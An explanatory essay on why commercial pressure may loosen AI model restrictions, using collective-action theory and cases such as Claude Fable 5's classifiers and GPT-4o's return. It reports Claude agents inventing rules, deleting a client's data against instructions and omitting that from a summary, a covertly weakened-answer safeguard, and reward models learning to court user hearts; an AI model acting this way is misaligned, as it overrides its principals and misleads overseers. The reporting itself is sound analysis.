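# Why pressure on the restrictions of deployed AI models may favour loosening them

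## What restrictions on AI models are and what the argument claims

Companies that offer AI models to the public limit what those models will do. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will both help a student with chemistry homework but decline to help someone make a chemical weapon. A restriction is any such limit that a company places on a deployed model, meaning one that customers already use. A company loosens a restriction when it makes a change after which the model, under the same conditions of use, does more of what the restriction ruled out, and tightens it when the model afterwards does less.

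Companies often loosen or tighten the restrictions on their AI models. According to one argument, the pressure to loosen them is stronger than the pressure to tighten them, whatever level of restriction their managers think is right.

### The layers of restriction

The deepest layer is training. A company takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further, first on good answers written by people or existing models, then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the training process scores them, and the kinds of answer that score highly become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the score as a weighted mix of signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Changing the weights on these signals changes when the model refuses requests. OpenAI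 released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each with new training of this kind.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company adds to conversations, on top of the trained model. It is the fastest layer to change. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt on a Sunday night, while returning to the earlier model took around 24 hours.

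Classifiers are smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A company can retrain them without changing the main model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When these classifiers block a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, which is called a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

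A written usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and company policy also sets the targets for training and classifiers. OpenAI, for example, announced in February 2025 that it would give more weight to "intellectual freedom" in its moderation.

Other restrictions depend on who is asking. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, applies extra safeguards (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). If the estimate is uncertain, the system treats the user as a minor, and Android Authority reported that an adult in that position has to send a selfie to an outside verification firm to regain full access. The estimate can also change later, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, so an adult's restrictions may tighten even though OpenAI has changed no rule.

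Access tiers apply the same principle to vetted customers. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, is available only to a small group of approved partners. The company loosens a restriction when it admits more partners, even if it changes none of the filters on Fable 5.

### Changes that nobody announces

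Users learn of some changes from the company and of others by accident. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a restriction that it had disclosed only in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers protested within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had promised to make the restriction visible. Anthropic kept the restriction, but such requests now fall back openly to a weaker model.

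Filters can also change in small ways. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after Fable 5's release but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. One question asked twice is weak evidence that the filter changed, since a filter may treat a borderline request differently from one try to the next.

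Repeated testing is more reliable. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and counted the refusals. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from refusing 20% of the pages on Israel's global image to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%, but only two pages accounted for the rise. OpenAI had announced neither change, and Dai and colleagues could only guess at the causes. They ruled out chance for a similar rise in GPT-4.1, because over 100 repeated runs the model refused the page "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated control page.

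Those two changes tightened restrictions, but the change that OpenAI did announce was a loosening. It said GPT-5 would refuse less than GPT-4.1, and the overall refusal rates were indeed 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, against 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without these refusals, the rates are roughly 1.1% for GPT-5 and 1.2% for GPT-4.1, so on this test GPT-5 may have been hardly looser about the subjects themselves. (Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason.) In an audit of chatbots on election topics, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found an unannounced loosening. The share of prompts on which Microsoft's Copilot applied moderation had dropped to roughly 30% when the auditors repeated their tests. These few cases cannot show whether tightening or loosening is more common.

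### Two kinds of error, and a worked example

A restriction can fail when the system blocks or refuses a harmless request (a false positive, or over-refusal) or when it answers a harmful one (a false negative). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard example of a false positive, in which a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program, and the model refuses because of the word "kill". Training a model to refuse more harmful prompts tends to make it refuse more harmless ones too, so a test of restrictions has to count both errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* does this with one set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which a model should answer, and another set of harmful prompts, which it should refuse.

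Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so as to miss fewer harmful ones. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a filter, because someone who gets only slightly past the filter reaches material that is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It accepted still more false positives in June 2026. After a government order had suspended the model, it trained a new classifier that blocks one reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

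To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the company can choose among three filters.

| Filter | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 95 | 5 | 20,000 |
| Narrow | 80 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Better | 95 | 5 | 2,000 |

Because harmful requests are so rare, even the best of the three filters blocks about 21 harmless requests for every harmful one. The broad filter blocks about 210.

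A company that replaces the broad filter with the narrow one loosens its restriction. The model then answers 18,000 more harmless requests and 15 more harmful ones, or one more harmful request for every 1,200 harmless ones. If the company instead replaces the broad filter with the better one, the model answers the same 18,000 additional harmless requests and no additional harmful ones. This improves the restriction's aim without loosening it. Users experience the two changes identically, because each removes nine in ten of the wrongful blocks. Telling the changes apart requires knowing how many harmful requests the model answered.

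Developers can make restrictions more precise, reducing refusals of harmless queries without weakening protection. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", which the company trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the successor system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic and resisted attacks better. It screens every exchange with a check of the model's internal activity that needs little computing, and a stronger classifier then examines whatever looks suspicious. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so that stage can be oversensitive. These figures are the company's own.

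When the better filter is not available, the choice between the broad and narrow filters depends on how bad a harmful answer is. If a wrongly blocked request does 1 unit of harm and a harmful answer does 1,200, the two filters tie, because total harm is 20,000 + 5 × 1,200 = 26,000 units with the broad filter and 2,000 + 20 × 1,200 = 26,000 with the narrow one. The company should choose the narrow filter if a harmful answer does less harm than that, and the broad one if it does more. Fallback favours the broad filter, because a user who gets a somewhat weaker answer loses less than a user who gets none.

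### The argument

Two rules are equally mistaken when their errors do the same total damage. This happens at 1,200 units, where the broad filter is too strict and the narrow one too loose. The argument is that the two mistakes will still draw very different reactions. It has five premises, one for each force.

1. The cost of a wrongly blocked request falls at once on a particular person, who knows about it. The cost of a wrongly answered one mostly falls on people outside the conversation, who seldom know that a restriction could have protected them.
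2. The people who run into restrictions most often are heavy users, and they complain where the company will hear them.
3. The figures by which a company judges a change to its product, such as how many users return each day or the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, get worse when the model refuses more. They do not improve when a refusal prevents a harm.
4. A dissatisfied user can leave for a rival that is glad to have the business.
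5. A restriction that works leaves no event behind it, so its defenders cannot point to the harm it prevented.

Conclusion: of two equally mistaken rules, the too-strict one meets more demand for correction than the too-loose one.

This state of affairs is asymmetric pressure. The premises describe tendencies, and the argument does not need all of them, so it can still hold in a weaker form if one is false. Some of the five premises overlap, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. A user who leaves for a rival (premise 4) also lowers the usage figures (premise 3), and premises 1 and 5 both rely on the absence of complaints from people who would defend the restriction but don't know they have a reason to. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the premises, that no opposing force, such as a regulator, a lawsuit or a scandal, creates as much demand for tightening.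 Without that assumption, the conclusion holds only other things being equal.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Readers can confuse the claim that pressure favours loosening with three stronger claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that companies loosen restrictions more often than they tighten them, that the level of restriction falls over time, and that it ends up lower than it should be.

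Pressure consists of demands from users, rivals and critics, which a company can refuse. Showing that loosening is more frequent would therefore require counting actual changes, including unannounced ones. Even if most changes were loosenings, restrictions could still become tighter overall, because changes differ in size. If a company loosened a filter nine times, cutting the number of blocked requests by 1% each time, and then tightened it once in a way that doubled the number, the filter would block about 83% more requests than at the start. Restrictions could plausibly behave like this, with small, frequent changes in one direction (drift) and large, rare ones in the other (shock). A company could also loosen every model after launch and still become stricter from one model to the next, because a new model can start with tighter restrictions. Fable 5, for example, began with a larger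 safety margin than its predecessors.

No record of pressure can settle whether the level ends up too low, because that is a question about value. In the invented example, suppose each harmful answer counts as a loss of 100 units. The total loss is then 20,500 units with the broad filter and 4,000 with the narrow one, so the company would be wrong to resist the complaints. If each harmful answer counts as a loss of 10,000 units instead, the totals are 70,000 and 202,000, and the company would be wrong to give in. The complaints are the same in both cases because they come from the same 20,000 blocked requests.

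A company should loosen a rule that began too strict, and some rules begin that way by design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it would otherwise have had to delay general release by weeks or months. It narrowed the filter in August. Pressure that speeds up such a correction does some good, but it continues after the correction is complete. The narrow filter still blocks 2,000 harmless requests, and the people who sent them have as much reason to complain as before, however much damage a harmful answer would do.

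## Who pays for a restriction and who complains about it

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why some groups organise to pursue a common interest while others with as much at stake do nothing. Researchers have mostly applied his reasoning to lobbying. It also supports the first premise of the argument about AI restrictions, because a wrongly blocked user has a reason to complain, while the people the restriction protects have hardly any.

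### Olson's reasoning

Olson considered benefits that reach everyone in a group if they reach anyone, such as clean air or the repeal of a tax. A member who works for such a benefit bears the full burden of that work but receives only their own share of the gain. If they care only about their own gain, they act when that share outweighs the burden and otherwise do nothing, however much the whole group would gain. They also get the benefit if somebody else does the work, so each member is tempted to leave it to the others, which economists call free riding.

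The larger the group, the smaller each member's share of a given gain. Olson concluded that large groups usually stay unorganised unless someone compels the members to contribute or contributors get a "selective incentive", a benefit that other members don't get, such as a discount or a magazine. According to Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, political economists applied the same logic to pollution. Millions of citizens each have a small stake in clean air, while the cost of regulation falls on a few companies that are already fairly well organised, so the companies should usually win.

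Suppose a rule for an AI model costs 100,000 frequent users $50 a year each in lost time and worse answers, but spares 100 million other people an expected harm of 10 cents each. Writing a complaint about the rule, or a letter defending it, takes $5 worth of effort.

| | Frequent users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Stake per person | $50 | $0.10 |
| Total stake | $5 million | $10 million |
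| Net gain to a person whose letter succeeds | $45 | −$4.90 |

The rule is worth keeping because it prevents $10 million of harm and costs $5 million. But only the frequent users have anything to gain by writing to the company, so it hears only from them.

This version is too simple because it assumes that a single letter succeeds. If each letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the company's decision, a frequent user can expect to gain only 5 cents from $5 of effort, and so stays silent too. But whatever the odds, a frequent user has 500 times as much to gain as anyone else, so frequent users are the first to complain as complaining gets easier. At odds of 1 in 1,000, they complain and everyone else stays silent whenever the effort of complaining is worth between a hundredth of a cent and 5 cents. Clicking a thumbs-down button takes about that little effort. A post on social media takes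 more, but it can bring its author attention or a reply from the company's staff, which works as a selective incentive.

The larger group in the example could win if one person wrote on behalf of all 100 million, spending $5 to protect $10 million. By Olson's reasoning, though, no ordinary member has a motive to take on that job.

### Three restrictions in Wilson's table

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many, and he named the four combinations. Three common restrictions on AI models each fit a different one of these combinations.

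| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight each other | Client politics: the beneficiaries organise and the payers hardly notice (self-harm) |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: the payers resist, and somebody has to act for the public (biology questions) | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise (sexual content) |

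Restrictions on biology questions hinder biologists and medical researchers the most, and they benefit everyone by slightly lowering the risk of a deliberately caused epidemic. This is the combination in Olson's example, and the complaints about Claude Fable 5's biology filter came from the side he would expect. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi, who otherwise admired the model, complained that the filter sent users to a weaker one for a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions".

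Anthropic has since given the complainants much of what they wanted. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, it made the filter more accurate without loosening the restriction. It also gives more professionals access to Mythos, the less restricted version. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply through a recently expanded verification programme. That is a loosening, but it may also reduce later pressure on Fable. The laboratories that qualify are probably the ones best able to get their complaints heard, and the students and hobbyists still subject to the filter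 each have less at stake.

Sexual content is harder to classify. Most adults lose little if a model won't write an explicit scene, and the benefits are spread over young users, their parents and people who would rather not see such material. But a novelist who writes erotica, or someone in a romantic exchange with a chatbot, loses much more, which moves the case towards the entrepreneurial box. OpenAI (2026) said in January that it was working towards a version of ChatGPT for adults over 18, and that it had introduced age prediction to support this. If an adult version removes the restriction for verified adults, the case moves further towards that box, because the remaining burden falls on adults whom the system mistakes for minors, a much smaller group with a much stronger grievance.

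Rules on self-harm typically make a model decline to describe methods and point the user to a helpline. A nurse or a crime writer occasionally goes without an answer, and someone who wanted to talk may resent being given a telephone number. The benefit goes mainly to a few people at acute risk and to their families. They are unlikely to organise in support of the rule, because the people it will save don't know this in advance. This makes them an exception to Wilson's account, on which such groups should organise and get their way easily. Farmers do so when they lobby for price supports that add a little to everyone's shopping bill, but they know beforehand that they will benefit.

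### When the harm of a lax rule falls on one family

The self-harm case points to a weakness in the first premise, which assumes that the harm from a restriction falls heavily on a few people and the harm from a lax rule is spread thinly over many. Often it is the other way round. Most refusals delay users by half a minute, because they can rephrase the request, search the web or accept an answer from a weaker model, while a harmful answer may contribute to a death.

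The harm from a lax rule can be spread across all users before it happens and concentrated on a few families afterwards. Suppose a lax rule on self-harm leads to ten additional deaths a year among 100 million users, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million. The total is $100 million a year, so each user's expected loss is $1, too little to justify a letter that costs $5. After the deaths, ten families have lost $10 million each, and almost any effort is worthwhile for them.

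So the premise holds only until the harm occurs. Blocked users complain every day. Demands for a stricter rule come after the harm and all at once, from people with evidence of what happened, sometimes in a wrongful-death suit. Such a suit depends on the family finding the conversation and connecting it with the death. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster may never learn that a model helped write the messages.

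Refusals also affect customers unevenly, which averages hide. Anthropic expected Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research to affect 0.03% of traffic, coming from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*. If that traffic were spread evenly over all customers, the limit would affect about one in 3,300 of each customer's requests, and hardly anyone would notice. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, it would affect at least 30% of their requests. They probably send more than average, which would lower that share, but the limit would still fall on a small number of AI developers.

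The first premise is therefore most convincing for restrictions on specialised subjects such as biology, cybersecurity and AI research, where the filter repeatedly blocks the same small group of professionals. It is much less convincing for self-harm, where refusals are spread over many users and a single failure can devastate a household.

### Why diffuse interests sometimes win

Olson's reasoning suggests that the public should nearly always lose to a small group with a lot at stake, but several later scholars doubted this. Gary Becker, in *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), treated politics as a contest in which each side responds to the other's pressure. A policy that takes from one group to give to another usually costs the losers more than it brings the winners. The bigger this gap, the more the losers have at stake for every dollar the winners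 would gain, and the harder they resist. In the invented example, removing the rule would give frequent users $5 million and cost everyone else $10 million. Becker would expect its removal to meet more resistance than the removal of a rule that saved the public only $5 million.

Applied to AI, this would mean that loosening slows down as it proceeds, because each further step does more harm and provokes more opposition. But this happens only if the people who lose more also push back more. Someone who bears an expected harm of 10 cents and can't trace it to a filter setting has no reason to push back. Becker, like Olson, held that politically successful groups tend to be small compared with the groups that pay for their benefits, since a burden spread over more people provokes less resistance from each.

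Croley (2000), in *Public Interest Regulation*, looked at the officials who decide rather than at the interest groups Becker had studied. In the account that Croley criticises, interest groups give politicians the money and votes they need for re-election, and politicians use their control over regulatory agencies' budgets and legal powers to get the groups the rules they want. Croley observed that agencies sometimes serve the broad public against well-funded opponents instead. He studied three such cases, including the US Environmental Protection Agency's standards for ozone and particles and the Food and Drug Administration's move against tobacco. He explained them partly by the officials' own convictions and partly by agencies' decision-making procedures, which can shield the agencies from politicians.

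An AI company has a similar chain of influence. Executives need revenue from customers, and they control the budget and authority of the staff who set restrictions. Croley's objection would apply here too if those staff followed a procedure that executives could not easily override. It doesn't apply automatically, because a company can set a classifier's threshold without consulting anyone outside the company, whereas US agencies generally have to invite public comment before they make a rule, and courts can review the result.

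American environmental policy, Melnick's own subject, is the best-known counterexample to Olson's prediction. Environmental rules became stricter over time although their benefits were spread very widely. Foundations paid the early costs of some campaign groups, courts awarded lawyers' fees that paid for the next case, and many members gave small sums simply because they believed in the cause. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader used an even cheaper method. He labelled politicians' votes as for or against consumers, and challengers used the labels at elections, so he didn't have to organise consumers themselves, which would have been nearly impossible. After this had worked a few times, the threat of a bad label was enough to influence how politicians voted.

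This seems unlikely to work on an AI company. Politicians feared Nader's labels because inattentive citizens could all vote. People who have never used ChatGPT have no equivalent power over OpenAI, and can put pressure on it only through a government, a court or its reputation. Melnick also cites Marver Bernstein's older and gloomier theory. Bernstein argued in 1955 that most regulation comes from brief moments of public anger. When the public loses interest, the regulator is left alone with the companies it regulates and gradually gives in to them. Melnick considers this theory seriously incomplete for environmental policy, because the campaign groups survived. It might fit AI restrictions better, at least while few lasting organisations monitor how those restrictions change.

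Free riding may also weaken the side that wants looser rules, since a biotechnology firm that dislikes a filter may well leave the complaining to some other firm. In *Collective Action and the Mobilization of Institutions*, Lowery, Gray and colleagues (2004) examined whether companies and local governments leave lobbying to others, as Olson said individuals do. For seven sectors of the economy, they calculated the share of institutions in each US state that had registered to lobby in 1997. If institutions free ride, a smaller share should register where there are more of them. They found strong evidence of free riding, and concluded that institutions and voluntary groups are more alike in this respect than researchers had assumed. They also noted earlier work showing that individuals free ride less often than Olson expected. So the gap between a well-organised few and a silent many is probably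 narrower than in the invented example.

### The return of GPT-4o

The second premise concerns the people who use a model most. In August 2025, a small group of heavy ChatGPT users got OpenAI to reverse a decision within days. The company had released GPT-5 on a Thursday and at the same time removed the older models that users had been able to choose, including GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the reaction. Some users had lost a tool they had built their work around, and others had lost something closer to a companion. One Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post got 10,000 upvotes. On Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back. He later wrote that withdrawing it so suddenly had been a mistake.

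When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it gave users renewed access to a flattering manner that it had tried to reduce in GPT-5. GPT-4o was the model that received the flattering update of April 2025, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 flattered less. The restoration was not a clear case of loosening, though, because OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o in order to restrict anything.

After restoring GPT-4o to ChatGPT, OpenAI kept it for about six months. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000 people, although the number of daily users is lower. Most users could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. It was also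 no longer the default, which few users ever change.

The protesters who wanted to keep the model only delayed its retirement, but those who wanted its warmth did better. OpenAI said in announcing the retirement that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI had an interest in showing that it had listened before retiring the model, and it might have added these settings anyway. If its account is right, a few paying users changed a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and the change outlasted the model they were defending. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to deal with "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", which it listed among the complaints of users generally.

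Users' devotion to a model doesn't have this effect by itself. A few days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had just shut off. Platformer described eulogies and a mock resurrection ritual but didn't report that Anthropic changed its mind. The group was small, and it met after the decision had taken effect.

### How the heaviest users fared in a trial

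A trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab gives companies a reason to doubt that the people who use their product most know best what is good about it. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and had them use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Each group had one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or whatever the participant liked). The participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that resembles an addiction.

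In all the groups, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot each day tended to end up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and to show more signs of problematic use. This pattern was clearer than the differences between the assigned versions and topics. Voice versions at first seemed to protect people against loneliness and dependence better than text did, but the advantage shrank among the heaviest users.

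This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed anyone, because Fang and colleagues assigned the version and the topic at random but let participants decide how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and it did not study who complains to companies. Still, either explanation is a problem for a company that takes its heaviest users as a guide. If heavy use makes people worse off, giving these users more of what they ask for may harm them. If people who are already struggling use the product most, the company hears disproportionately from the users some of its restrictions are meant to protect.

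The result applies only to certain heavy users. A biologist who sends Claude 200 questions a day about protein folding is also a heavy user, but the trial gives no evidence that she misjudges her own interests. She may be right that a filter blocks harmless work, but she can't see how many harmful requests the same filter stops.

### The protest against Fable 5's hidden limits

Expert users of this kind led the June 2026 protest against Fable 5's limit on AI research, under which the model secretly weakened its answers. The limit covered pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), the infrastructure for training across many computers, and AI chip design. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or give the model a little extra training, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App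 Posts Receipts* (2026).

The critics had a stake in the restriction and an audience. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models and objected to losing a tool for his work, and Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist. Some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. Secrecy thus lost the company the support of people who might otherwise have defended the restriction.

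Users quickly got an apology from Anthropic and a promise of an open fallback to a weaker model, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out that the company did not reverse the policy.

The restriction may even have become broader. Anthropic told WIRED that a hidden safeguard can be narrower because it is harder to probe and work around. A visible one has to be broader and will catch more harmless requests, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, which reprints WIRED's report. Suppose that the hidden limit affected 300 of every million requests, Anthropic's figure of 0.03%, and that the visible one has to affect 600 to stop the same attempts. The change then tightened the restriction for researchers whose harmless requests are among the extra 300.

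On the other hand, each affected user loses less. A researcher who knows that a weaker model answered can discount the answer or take the question elsewhere, while a secretly weakened answer might have wasted days of their work. The notice also helps someone building a rival model, who can rephrase a request until the notice no longer appears, so the change may have loosened the restriction for determined users. Without figures on how many requests each version caught, nobody outside Anthropic can say which effect was larger. Users won disclosure, so it would be a mistake to count the episode as a case in which they forced a company to loosen a restriction.

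Disclosure affects later pressure. When the limit was hidden, people whose harmless requests it caught did not know they had lost anything, so they could not complain. Now each of them sees a notice, which gives Anthropic a steady stream of people with a specific complaint. Anthropic also warned them in advance that there would be more false positives.

Anthropic also had more reason to keep this restriction than most of its others. It told Fortune (2026) that its terms of service forbid customers to use its models to create competing AI systems, and that it did not want foreign adversaries to erode the American lead in chips and software. The restriction therefore has a concentrated beneficiary, Anthropic, as well as a diffuse one, the public. That puts it largely in the interest-group box of Wilson's table, where none of the other three restrictions fell. Melnick describes similar alliances,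 which the economist Bruce Yandle called "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists want bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same law because it shuts their competitors. A restriction that protects both the public and the company's market position is likely to withstand more complaints than one that protects only the public.

### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

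The secrecy of June was still doing damage in the last week of November, when developers accused Claude of deliberately spoiling their work, especially work on AI. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which retells a TechCrunch report, quotes the startup founder Pietro Schirano as saying that Claude models tried to sabotage AI research at every stage. Schirano wrote an add-on called "DoNotSabotage", which sends work to rival models instead.

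The most detailed accusation concerned a matchmaking company, Keeper, rather than AI research. Jake Kozloski, who runs Keeper, asked a Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, to check whether Claude had sabotaged the company's code. The check found that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone. According to logs that Kozloski published and Freedom Bunker summarised, Keeper's staff had told Claude to keep all such preferences unless they made the matching less accurate. One of Claude's helper agents then labelled ethnicity a "protected trait", another added skin tone, and a later one deleted the preferences as a bug fix. Keeper said that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

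Edwin Arbus, who works on Anthropic's communications, replied for the company that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He attributed much of the behaviour to overcaution, in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". He confirmed that Anthropic had run hidden safeguards against some AI research during the first two days after Fable 5's launch. He also said that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research, which makes the model less capable at that work but, in his account, doesn't make it sabotage anything. According to the system card, as thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation group METR had tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A limit of this kind produces no notice in the conversation because no request is blocked.

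Much of the evidence for sabotage is weak. Kozloski asked Neon a leading question, and another developer told Neon to look for "unnecessary guardrails" before it classed 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". One user got Claude to write "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", but Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, objected that questioning a model proves nothing. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* reports his argument that a model confronted after a disappointing session will usually apologise, whether or not it made a bad choice. Keeper's logs are better evidence because they record what the agents did at the time. They support the claims that Claude broke its instructions and that one of its summaries for Keeper's leadership left out the change to skin tone, but they don't show that Anthropic trained it to do so. One of the people Kozloski invited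 to check the logs also found that Claude had told an engineer about the dropped preferences.

If Arbus is right, the users were complaining about a restriction that no company had imposed. Anthropic faces much the same pressure either way, because a customer whose code ignores an instruction doesn't care whether the rule came from a policy document or from a helper agent during a task. The obvious remedy is to train Claude to invent fewer rules and defer more to its instructions. That could be an improvement with no downside, or it could also weaken caution that Anthropic wanted.

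Keeper's case also shows that a complaint can come from someone other than the people a restriction disadvantaged. The members who lost their preferences had no way of knowing, and the chief executive, who had his company's reputation at stake and an audience on social media, spoke for them. Nobody spoke for the members whom others screen out by skin tone, who might have gained from the rule and also had no way of knowing that it existed.

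## Usage figures and user ratings as tests of a restriction

Few users complain in public, so a company judges what the rest think of a change by how often they return and how they rate the model's answers. According to the third premise, these figures get worse when the model refuses more but do not improve when a refusal prevents harm. They can influence an update during training, as part of the score the model learns from, and before release, when the company decides whether the update is good enough.

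### Ratings as a training signal

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model produces, and the model produces far more answers than people could read. Companies therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give. Several reward models can contribute to the weighted score, such as one each for helpfulness, safety and users' approval.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which of its chatbot's answers users would mark with a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people seldom like a refusal even when the chatbot is right to refuse. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues left the data largely unfiltered and relied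 on a separate safety score to counteract the bias.

They then trained three versions of a Llama model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. As the weight on hearts rose, safety's share of the total fell from 30% to 27% and then to 23%, although its own weight hadn't changed. Both versions trained on hearts scored worse on safety than the one trained without them. The safety score is a model's estimate, so the drop doesn't show how many more harmful requests these versions would answer.

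In a live test, the third version got 28% more hearts than the first. Users often give a heart as they leave, so the model had learned to say goodbye unprompted, and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

So a company can weaken a restriction during training just by adding a reward for something else. Paid raters can have the same bias as users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined five AI assistants and concluded that they flatter partly because people and reward models sometimes prefer flattering answers.

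### What a refusal does to the figures

Once a company has trained a candidate model, it usually runs an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

Refusals do badly on all of these measures. In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the model had made up. Adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, still below satisfaction with the made-up answers. Pasch analysed about 50,000 votes from side-by-side comparisons and found that an answer normally had a 36% chance of winning, but a refusal on ethical grounds had only an 8% chance.

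The effect of refusals on use is less uniform. Kireyev (2026) estimated it in *RAW* without running an experiment. A model's wording is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request that it answers on another occasion. Kireyev compared such refusals and answers in two public collections of conversations to see whether the user sent another message. Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six.

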